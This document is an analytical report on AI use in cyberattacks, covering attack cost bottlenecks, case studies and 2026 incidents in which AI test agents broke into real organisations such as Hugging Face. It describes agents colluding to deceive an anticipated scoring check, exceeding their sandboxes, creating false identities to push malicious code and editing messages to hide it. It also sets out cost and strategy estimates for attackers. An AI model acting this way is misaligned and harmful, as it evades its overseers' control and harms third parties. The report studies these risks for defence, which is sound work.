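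The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score. If the relationship is linear, skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. This is weak evidence that AI makes skill unimportant, because the score measures how concerning an account looks, not what the attacker achieved. Trials in which novices attempt the same tasks with and without AI would test this better.

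GTG-1002 used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers, but it received the maximum score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to its harness, which let agents carry out one stage after another.

### Finding the steps that cost attackers most

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring how much cheaper AI makes an attack. Google's analysts had recorded over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. From these and other records of attacks, the researchers selected seven common types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.

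They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They used detailed timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was in past attacks, relative to the others. The next step is to test a model on the skills needed for the bottleneck stages, recording its success rate, its speed and how much expertise the user still needs. The results contribute to a score for how much the model reduces the time, effort and expertise needed for the whole attack.

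How much AI reduces the cost of an attack depends on whether it automates the most expensive stage. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, of which $8,000 pays an expert to find a flaw. If AI makes that stage ten times cheaper, the whole attack costs $2,800, even though people still do all the other work. With a 10% chance of success, the attacker would then need to gain $28,000 from a successful attack to break even, down from $100,000. Making the other stages ten times cheaper instead would reduce the cost only to $8,200.

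Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that cost estimates are subjective. Their 12,000 records are of attempts, so they show where attackers wanted help but not where they got it. The first results, now out of date, came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and related skills but only 6% on exploiting flaws. In Irregular's later tests, GPT-6 Astra was better at exploitation than at evasion. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a list of bottlenecks can go out of date within two years.

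### Whether full autonomy is the right yardstick

Irregular similarly argues against judging models mainly by whether they can complete an attack alone, which it calls an "autonomy-first bias". A model can fail such a test because a person has to help with one step, even if the model did the step that would otherwise require a rare expert. Irregular argues that once such steps become cheap, small companies lose the protection that a shortage of skilled attackers gave them, even if a person still directs each attack.

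The cases support Irregular's conclusion that attacks can do serious harm without being fully autonomous. Anthropic says people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its 2026 report. The attacker who targeted firewalls used AI largely to plan and write code, and still reached hundreds of devices.

There is less support for the claim that AI has greatly reduced the work involved in the hardest steps. The firewall attacker saved labour on easy steps but failed at the hard ones. Most of the other attacks that Anthropic describes relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. The zero-day that Google found and GTG-10007's laboratory work are closer to what Irregular has in mind, but Google may have stopped the planned attack before it began, and Anthropic doesn't report that any of GTG-10007's new exploits gave the group access to a victim's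 network. The French activist's attacks, with at least four victim websites, are the clearest example of a new flaw in actual use, but nobody knows what the activist could have done without AI.

Autonomy also matters more than the argument suggests, because it affects how many attacks one person can run. Suppose the cheaper attack in the example still takes 20 hours of a person's time. Someone who works 200 hours a month can run ten attacks in that time, however little the AI costs. If agents reduce the human time to two hours per attack, the same person can run 100. In one GTG-50014 operation, for example, the group's agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

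A better measure would be the human hours per successful intrusion and the skill those hours require. None of these reports gives both figures for a complete operation. A fair comparison would also need figures for similar attacks without AI, because criminals were already scanning the internet for exposed passwords before they had agents.

### What the reports can't show

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that evidence of AI use in real attacks has grown, but attributes that evidence to AI companies' own analyses. Each company sees only what its own users do. The firewall attacker used at least two providers, and Irregular points out that a more careful group could divide an attack among so many providers that none would recognise it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware leaves no record with its developer. The low share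 of Claude users who asked for help inside a network may therefore mean that attackers use other tools for that stage.

Successful attackers may also be less likely to appear in the reports. An AI company can miss an operation that looks like ordinary security work, and a victim who discovers the theft may be unable to tell that an agent was involved. Guru and colleagues analysed only accounts with enough detail to classify, so their sample probably over-represents long or careless operations.

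Success rates are not comparable between cases. The French activist got into a third of the recorded targets and GTG-1002 into perhaps a sixth, but a political party's website and a large technology company have very different defences. The counts also include different things, as the figure of more than 20 targets for the Russian spies covers organisations that appeared only in their plans or reconnaissance.

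Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so none of its cases shows what criminals or spies could do with those models.

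## Intrusions by AI agents that no person directed

In 2026, AI agents taking security tests also broke into real organisations when their attacks spread beyond the test systems. People had set the original tasks, but nobody chose the victims or approved the steps. These incidents therefore provide evidence about unsupervised work on live systems, while the espionage and criminal campaigns mostly do not.

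| Incident | Who supplied the computing | How targets came within reach | What the agents pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Containment failed, and the agents found exposed login credentials | Mainly information about how a test was scored |
| Claude at three organisations | Anthropic, using Irregular's test environments | An internet connection was open by mistake | The hidden string in a CTF |
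| AISI's tests | AISI | AISI deliberately allowed internet access | The hidden string in a cyber range |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company didn't yet know whose system it was. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

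OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws that Anthropic also used. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation of the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved.

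According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and took some private data. Within 13 hours of first running a command on one server, they had administrative access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

### An attack to learn about the scorer

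The agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a second check would review the record of their work and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents spent most of their effort over the next few days on ways to deceive the one they expected.

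The attack grew out of this effort. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, to learn from them how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. They did download private benchmark files, so some of them may have been looking for solutions. But METR and Redwood's explanation fits better, because an agent that can already produce the right answer has little reason to steal it.

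The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material. They caught Sol making errors and can't rule out that it misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their explanations of motive.

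The agents had an exact goal, but testing a cheat against the scorer ended an agent's run, so each had only one chance, as an intruder often does on a live network. Some agents risked their own runs to collect information for the others, which partly freed the group from this limit. Some of them had already seen the answer and expected the check they imagined to disqualify them anyway. An attacker could likewise sacrifice a few agents to learn how a defence reacts, provided the defence doesn't change in response.

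OpenAI also found that an agent was more likely to join the message exchange if its task was hard or its token budget for reasoning was large. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A larger budget gives an agent more time to find the intended solution or, if there isn't one, to try something else.

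When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to compromise other systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls related results preliminary, and nobody outside the company seems to have reproduced them. Even if they hold, an attacker would leave out instructions that told an agent to stay within bounds.

### Computing and defence at Hugging Face

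OpenAI supplied the computing, but it hasn't published the agents' budgets. If each of the 700 agents used 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's range The Last Ones, they would have cost about $161,000 in total at the $2.30 per million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra cost on Zero Energy. The true figure could be several times higher or lower. This estimate also leaves out the tens of thousands of other agents. An outside attacker might have to pay for many of those as well, since nobody could know in advance which ones would find a way in. For their investigation, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI to analyse the records.

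The agents used other people's computers to relay requests and store files, but neither investigation reports that they moved a model onto those computers. They depended on OpenAI's runs continuing. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of the main coordinators, and the attack faded. METR and Redwood don't know why this happened, though they suspect something outside the agents' control stopped the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

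Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for instance, an alert led staff to unusual activity in an ExploitGym run, and they decided to let the run continue.

Hugging Face's later reconstruction of the attack, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. If every action carried the same risk of ending the attack, that risk had to be about 1 in 25,000 or lower for the attack to have at least an even chance of lasting that long. Not every action touched Hugging Face's systems, so the risk for those that did may have been higher, but it was probably still far below the 0.1% to 2% used in the earlier examples.

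One reason may be that the main intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face says AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that they took longer in July. The defenders also lost time because commercial AI models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, which looked like requests for help with hacking. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

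OpenAI says the incident proves that agents can defeat "hardened production environments". The evidence that Hugging Face's systems were hardened is mixed. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which takes more skill than guessing passwords. But they began with login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. No outside assessment of Hugging Face's defences seems to be public.

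### Claude at three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation.

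All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks in environments operated by Irregular. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Claude got into the three organisations through weak passwords, unprotected pages and other basic weaknesses, without needing a new or complex flaw.

In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. Claude couldn't reach the simulated company, so it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

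In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to reach more of that company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

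The third incident involved an unreleased research model that scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. This looks like an improvement on Opus 4.7's behaviour, but Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three different situations.

The scan is a small example of how an agent can make up for a low success rate by trying many targets. No person had to select them, and any target with a basic weakness would do. But the flag was in the simulated network, so breaking into real companies couldn't complete the task. The exact goal made it possible to check the final answer, but it didn't keep the agents on the right target while they worked.

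Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It has a commercial interest in that interpretation because it sells the models, but the false instructions support it. The four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system are harder to explain this way. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, although the earliest incidents date from April.

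### AISI's tests with internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in July 2026, with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
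|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single line of work by Mythos 5. The table shows which models took such actions, but it's a poor guide to how often they would do so elsewhere.

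The rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 1 in 23,500 either, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins in runs that were supposed to be offline, while AISI also counted attempts and had provided the connection.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm but says that several attempts came close to succeeding.

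Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so the agents had worked unnoticed for up to three days.

OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within its limits. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But in other runs, agents went beyond the limits even though they had everything they needed, so fixing the tasks would probably reduce such behaviour but not end it.

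### Simulated supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victims will later install. The agent in AISI's tests tried to do this. AISI has since studied the behaviour in a simulation, where it can't affect real projects. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

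Greater skill on Astra's part may explain some of the difference. If AISI counted only completed attacks, the earlier models could have attempted almost as many as Astra but failed more often. Separate figures for attempts and completions would show how much of the increase comes from more frequent attempts and how much from a higher success rate.

This result and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because they cover different settings. The overview says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions in browsing and office work. A critical essay, *OpenAI’s Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that Astra improved most in tests resembling the Hugging Face incident. In one such test, based on ExploitGym, the rate of bad behaviour fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra. In realistic work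 settings, Astra's rate was still a third to a half of Sol's.

The essay concludes that OpenAI trained away the specific behaviour without correcting its cause, and that the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. That may be right, and AISI's result supports it. But another possible explanation is that attacking a stranger's server is easier to recognise as wrong than many things an agent might do in an office. A better test would use situations that look nothing like the July incident but give the agent the same incentive.

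### End-to-end attacks without a person

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* said that nobody had reported an end-to-end cyberattack by a general-purpose AI system. That is no longer true after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents chose the victim, broke in, spread through its network and took data without a person approving any of these steps. The statement may well have been correct when it appeared, since the earliest incidents that Anthropic found date from April.

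The Hugging Face incident also weakens the argument that agents can't work by trial and error on a live network, because hundreds of agents did so there for days. When one attempt failed, other agents continued, and none of them risked arrest or the loss of a carefully prepared operation. A spy agency has much more to lose from being noticed, which may be why GTG-1002 kept people in charge of the steps that were hard to undo.

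Choosing a victim was also easier for these agents than for most attackers. They went to Hugging Face because they expected to find material about their own test there. A spy or a thief has to work out which of thousands of organisations holds something valuable, and none of these incidents shows whether an AI agent can do that.

### Dependence on the organisations running the tests

None of the agents had to pay for the computing they ran on. Mythos 5 came closest to raising money in the second of Anthropic's incidents, when it tried several ways to pay for a phone number so that it could open an email account. Every attempt failed, and it then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. This is weak evidence that agents can't obtain money, because only one agent tried, and it needed a small sum and soon found a way to do without it. Human attackers have run whole campaigns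 on stolen API keys. An agent that collects credentials might find such keys too, but none of these reports describes one using them to keep itself running.

The intrusions were also short. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for less than three days, while a spy may need to keep access for months. But some of what the agents gained outlasted their runs. On 19 July, agents based on another unreleased OpenAI model found access material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's own systems and used it to regain administrative control there. Later agents in AISI's tests also reused accounts that earlier ones had created. A series of short runs could therefore keep an operation going, as long as someone kept starting new ones and the defenders didn't find what earlier runs had left.

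The companies found these cases by searching their own records, and Anthropic did so only after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with an attack involving 700 of them, so other developers may have missed smaller attacks.

There is less evidence on strong defences. The three victims in the Anthropic cases had basic weaknesses, the software registry's own security systems removed the malicious package, and one careful maintainer stopped the most elaborate attack in AISI's tests. GPT-6 Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges on Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark.

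## Who can operate automated offensive systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI gave the agents in these incidents a strong model, free computing and a working harness. Most would-be attackers have to find all three themselves, and many know little about hacking. AISI commissioned a trial from RAND, a non-profit research institute, to find out how much AI helps such people.

### Novices with chatbots, then with an agent

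*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. They worked on three attack chains, each a series of questions leading from the start of an attack to its goal. Half could consult leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI.

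Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but that difference wasn't significant either.

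The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't. If about half of each group finished, their completion rates would differ by up to 22 percentage points in 95% of such trials even if AI made no difference, so a real gain of 18 points could easily look like chance. The failures on the harder chains are more informative because they show that nearly all of these people needed more than a 2025 chatbot and eight hours.

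The models helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think this gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured how much public models helped novices with safeguards on, so a model that never refused might have helped more.

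RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The models were newer than those in the trial, and they now ran the commands themselves instead of advising a person. RAND's results don't separate the effects of these two changes, but rerunning the 2025 models as agents would. I think both probably matter, since a novice who gets good advice can still mistype a command or misread the result.

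The people prompting the models in the second study were researchers who had already run a trial on the same challenges. No novices took part, although Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target, so some of the reported times and costs may be too low for a fresh target. The targets were passive CTF challenges with known solutions, and RAND now recommends tests with active defenders.

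Results from one competition suggest that AI agents don't simply replace skill. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day capture-the-flag contest with 36 challenges, run by the training company Hack The Box. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from them, while less skilled teams did worse. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. One possible explanation is that a chatbot can teach beginners the basics, but using an agent takes enough skill to notice when it goes wrong. However, RAND's difference was not significant, and the teams that used agents may have differed from the others in many ways.

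Stronger models may need less supervision. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, left it working overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning.

This is good evidence that a person without security training can sometimes get an exploit, but Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers tried or how many nights produced nothing. The engineers were also far from typical novices, since they could program, had a model that almost nobody else could use, and worked alongside people who had built harnesses for this purpose. An attacker also needs more than an exploit. The attacker who broke into 600 firewalls had help from AI too, but got stuck when a network differed from the plan.

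Nobody seems to have run a trial in which novices use the agents of late 2026. Help Net Security notes that AISI's tests on Zero Energy did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

### Control over the strongest models

Developers try to keep their strongest models away from attackers. Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos Preview so that defenders could start repairing important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more from such models in the long run, but think attackers could gain more at first if developers release the models carelessly.

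Developers who sell access to their models to the public rely on the models refusing harmful requests and on monitoring accounts for misuse. Monitoring has stopped some operations, but often late. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002's espionage campaign only after the group had broken into several organisations.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The rule also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

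The government reportedly acted because someone had bypassed the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected that the flaws found this way were relatively simple and that other public models could find them too. According to Riegler and colleagues, the government lifted the order on 30 June, about three weeks after the models went offline. Researchers at the government's US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also had to meet conditions on detecting security risks, working on common standards and reporting malicious activity.

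The order showed that a government can withdraw a model worldwide within days. No public evidence shows whether it stopped any attacks, but it did take the models away from defenders. Riegler and colleagues think the dispute was hard to settle because there was no agreed way to measure how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 to measure this. A bypass scores 0 if a public tool could produce an equivalent result in an equivalent harness, in a reasonable time and without extra expert help.

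Account monitoring and licences don't stop someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The thief could use the newest model unmonitored, and the developer couldn't take it back. Intelligence agencies are probably the most capable of such a theft. They also need the least help with hacking, so a theft would add most to the danger if the weights then spread to others. The criminal GTG-50020 failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, but that is weak evidence that a leading agency would fail. OpenAI's own agents gained administrative control inside some of its systems in July, which shows that AI developers' internal defences have gaps.

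### How far open-weight models lag

Attackers don't need to steal open-weight models, because developers release them for anyone to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. It estimates that the open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

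AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran the models on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. Barry later made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of cyber ability.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
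| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The fourth row falls outside AISI's headline range. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. But these networks are closer to a real attack than the short tasks are, so an attacker who wants an agent to work alone may face the longer lag.

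Lyptus's estimate of how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, reported by The Decoder, happens to equal its estimate of how long time horizons take to double. The best open-weight model should therefore manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model can at the same time.

The number of months by which open-weight models trail closed ones is a poor measure of how much ability they lack, because progress is uneven. The two open-weight models AISI tested had caught up with closed models from late 2025 and early 2026. AISI warns that this is no basis for predicting whether open-weight models will soon match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

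Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July, was the first test of that. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, flaws through which the model ran its own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
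| The Last Ones, completed attempts | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. It completed one of its ten attempts, which shows that an open-weight model can complete an attack on a small, vulnerable network without help once someone has given it initial access. Because it made so few attempts, its true completion rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison understates Kimi K3's usefulness to someone who would otherwise have to use those models' public versions.

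The gap is widest in writing exploits for a browser's JavaScript engine. Someone restricted to Kimi K3 could still try to break in using stolen passwords or flaws in old, unpatched software, which is how most of the documented attackers got in.

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.3. That model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. That would be a serious defect for an attacker who needs an agent to avoid detection.

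Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help with any task that V4-Pro sometimes completes, but they may not help with The Last Ones, because every attempt could stall at a step the model can't manage.

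### The hardware for a very large model

Anyone who wants to run such a model privately needs enough memory to hold it. The basic requirement is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Compressing them to 4 bits halves that, perhaps with some loss of ability. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 35 chips at 8 bits or 18 at 4 bits. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so in practice an operator needs 40 or 24 chips. Long attacks need extra memory for the text the model is processing.

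At about $4.50 per chip per hour, the price in Wei and colleagues' experiment, 24 chips cost roughly $78,000 a month and 40 cost roughly $130,000. That is too much for most individuals but affordable for a successful criminal group. Smaller open-weight models need far less computing power.

Few attackers need private hardware, because many companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. At AISI's prices, $78,000 would buy about 1,700 full attempts at The Last Ones with GLM-5.2. Private hardware is mainly worth the money to someone who wants to hide the work from a hosting company or train the model further.

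### A search costing $2 million

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, which took 1,000 runs at just under $20 each, offers a basis for a larger budget. Suppose an attacker wants to search 100 programs as thoroughly:

100 programs × 1,000 runs × $20 = $2 million

A leading intelligence agency, a large AI developer, a mid-level state or a big security firm with a client or investor behind it could easily pay this. Ransomware victims pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so the most successful criminal groups could probably afford it too, but they might prefer to spend the money on stolen passwords that work today. An individual would have to run a smaller search, such as one program searched thoroughly for $20,000, or ten programs with 100 runs each.

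The sum assumes the buyer has access to Mythos Preview, which cost $20 a run. An attacker with an open-weight model might pay less per run but find fewer flaws, and might never find some of them, however much they spent.

It also leaves out most of the human work. Someone has to choose the 100 programs, get them running and prepare the harness. If each search produced 30 findings, in line with the several dozen from OpenBSD, there would be 3,000 to sort. At four hours per finding, this would take one expert 12,000 hours, or more than six years, and add $1.2 million at $100 an hour. An attacker can avoid much of this sorting by keeping only the findings that an agent turns into working exploits, but then has to pay for the extra runs.

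After finding flaws in popular software, an attacker still has to find victims who use it, break into their systems, avoid detection and make use of what they take. Some of the flaws will lose their value in the meantime, because defenders are searching the same programs and may fix those flaws first.

### Six kinds of operator

The comparison below is a rough judgement about typical members of each group, based on the cases and experiments. The entries for intelligence agencies are the least certain because agencies publish so little.

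| Operator | Model access | Computing | Target access | Checking results | Ability to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Public and open-weight models | Up to a few thousand dollars | Public software, cheap devices, exposed services | Crashes, logins that work | Mostly easy targets, unless already skilled |
| Criminal group | Public and open-weight models | Millions for the richest groups | The same, plus stolen passwords | Tests on copies, then the ransom itself | Strong at theft and extortion |
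| Security firm | Public models and sometimes restricted ones | Depends on clients' budgets | Clients' code and networks, with permission | Experts on the staff | High, within the client's limits |
| Mid-level state | Open-weight models, and closed ones while the producing country allows it | Millions, but perhaps few chips of its own | Domestic systems, some foreign ones | A small number of specialists | Limited by skilled staff |
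| Leading intelligence agency | Probably restricted models from its own country | Very large | Foreign networks it has already entered | Laboratories and intelligence analysts | Very high, but detection is costly |
| AI developer | Its own unreleased models, without safeguards | The largest | Public software, partners' systems by agreement | Purpose-built graders and hired experts | High technical skill, but no lawful reason to attack |

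AI developers have the best models and the most computing power, and can check results as well as anyone. Law and reputation should keep them from attacking third parties, but in 2026 their agents did so because they were poorly contained. A developer that tests carelessly may therefore be more dangerous than many criminals who have weaker models and worse harnesses.

Automation may make the most difference to mid-level states, which have money and lasting reasons to spy on their neighbours but too few skilled operators. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites evidence that even Russia ran short. In the weeks after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyberattacks became much cruder as it used up what it had prepared. AI agents could take over part of that work. A state that relies on foreign models could lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did in June, which makes open-weight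 models attractive even when they are weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to such states as a hedge for defence, and the same reasoning applies to attack.

Criminals gain more from agents that let one person rob several companies at once than from better exploits, because so many victims can be breached in easier ways.

### A forecast of fully autonomous campaigns

Each of these operators would need fewer skilled people if an agent could run a whole campaign. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report for IAPS by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, examines what would follow if agents could do this as well as the best criminal groups or state-backed hackers. To meet the report's minimum standard, an agent must be able to conduct an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least $1 million.

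An AI agent carrying out attacks without human direction would need more than hacking skill. It would also have to set up its own servers, coordinate its copies, obtain computing power and money, avoid detection and shutdown, and improve itself as defences changed. If people direct the operation, they can do some of this for the agent, but investigators are then more likely to trace the attack to them.

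Ee and colleagues expect states to use these agents first. As prices fall and the components become standard products, criminal groups and less capable states would get them too. An average criminal group might then have skills that only the US National Security Agency's elite hackers have now. Poorly funded organisations such as local utilities and hospitals would suffer most, because many of them already fail to keep up with basic security.

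They suggest 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents will become feasible, but call the extrapolation behind it naive. It assumes that the length of tasks models can complete will keep doubling every seven months in software engineering and every eight months in hacking. It also assumes that the test tasks represent what a real campaign requires.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the second assumption. AISI's best models had a time horizon of about 14 hours, and three months of full-time work is about 480 hours. The number of doublings needed is

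log₂(480 / 14) ≈ 5.1

Starting in mid-2026, this takes until late 2029 at eight months per doubling, or until mid-2028 at AISI's newer estimate of 4.7 months. These dates are for one hacker's work. If the agent had to manage the combined work of 20 hackers as a single task of 9,600 hours, it would need about 9.4 doublings, which would take until late 2032 at the slower rate or early 2030 at the faster one. A campaign can be divided among many agents, so the dates for one hacker's work may be more accurate, provided that the agents coordinate well.

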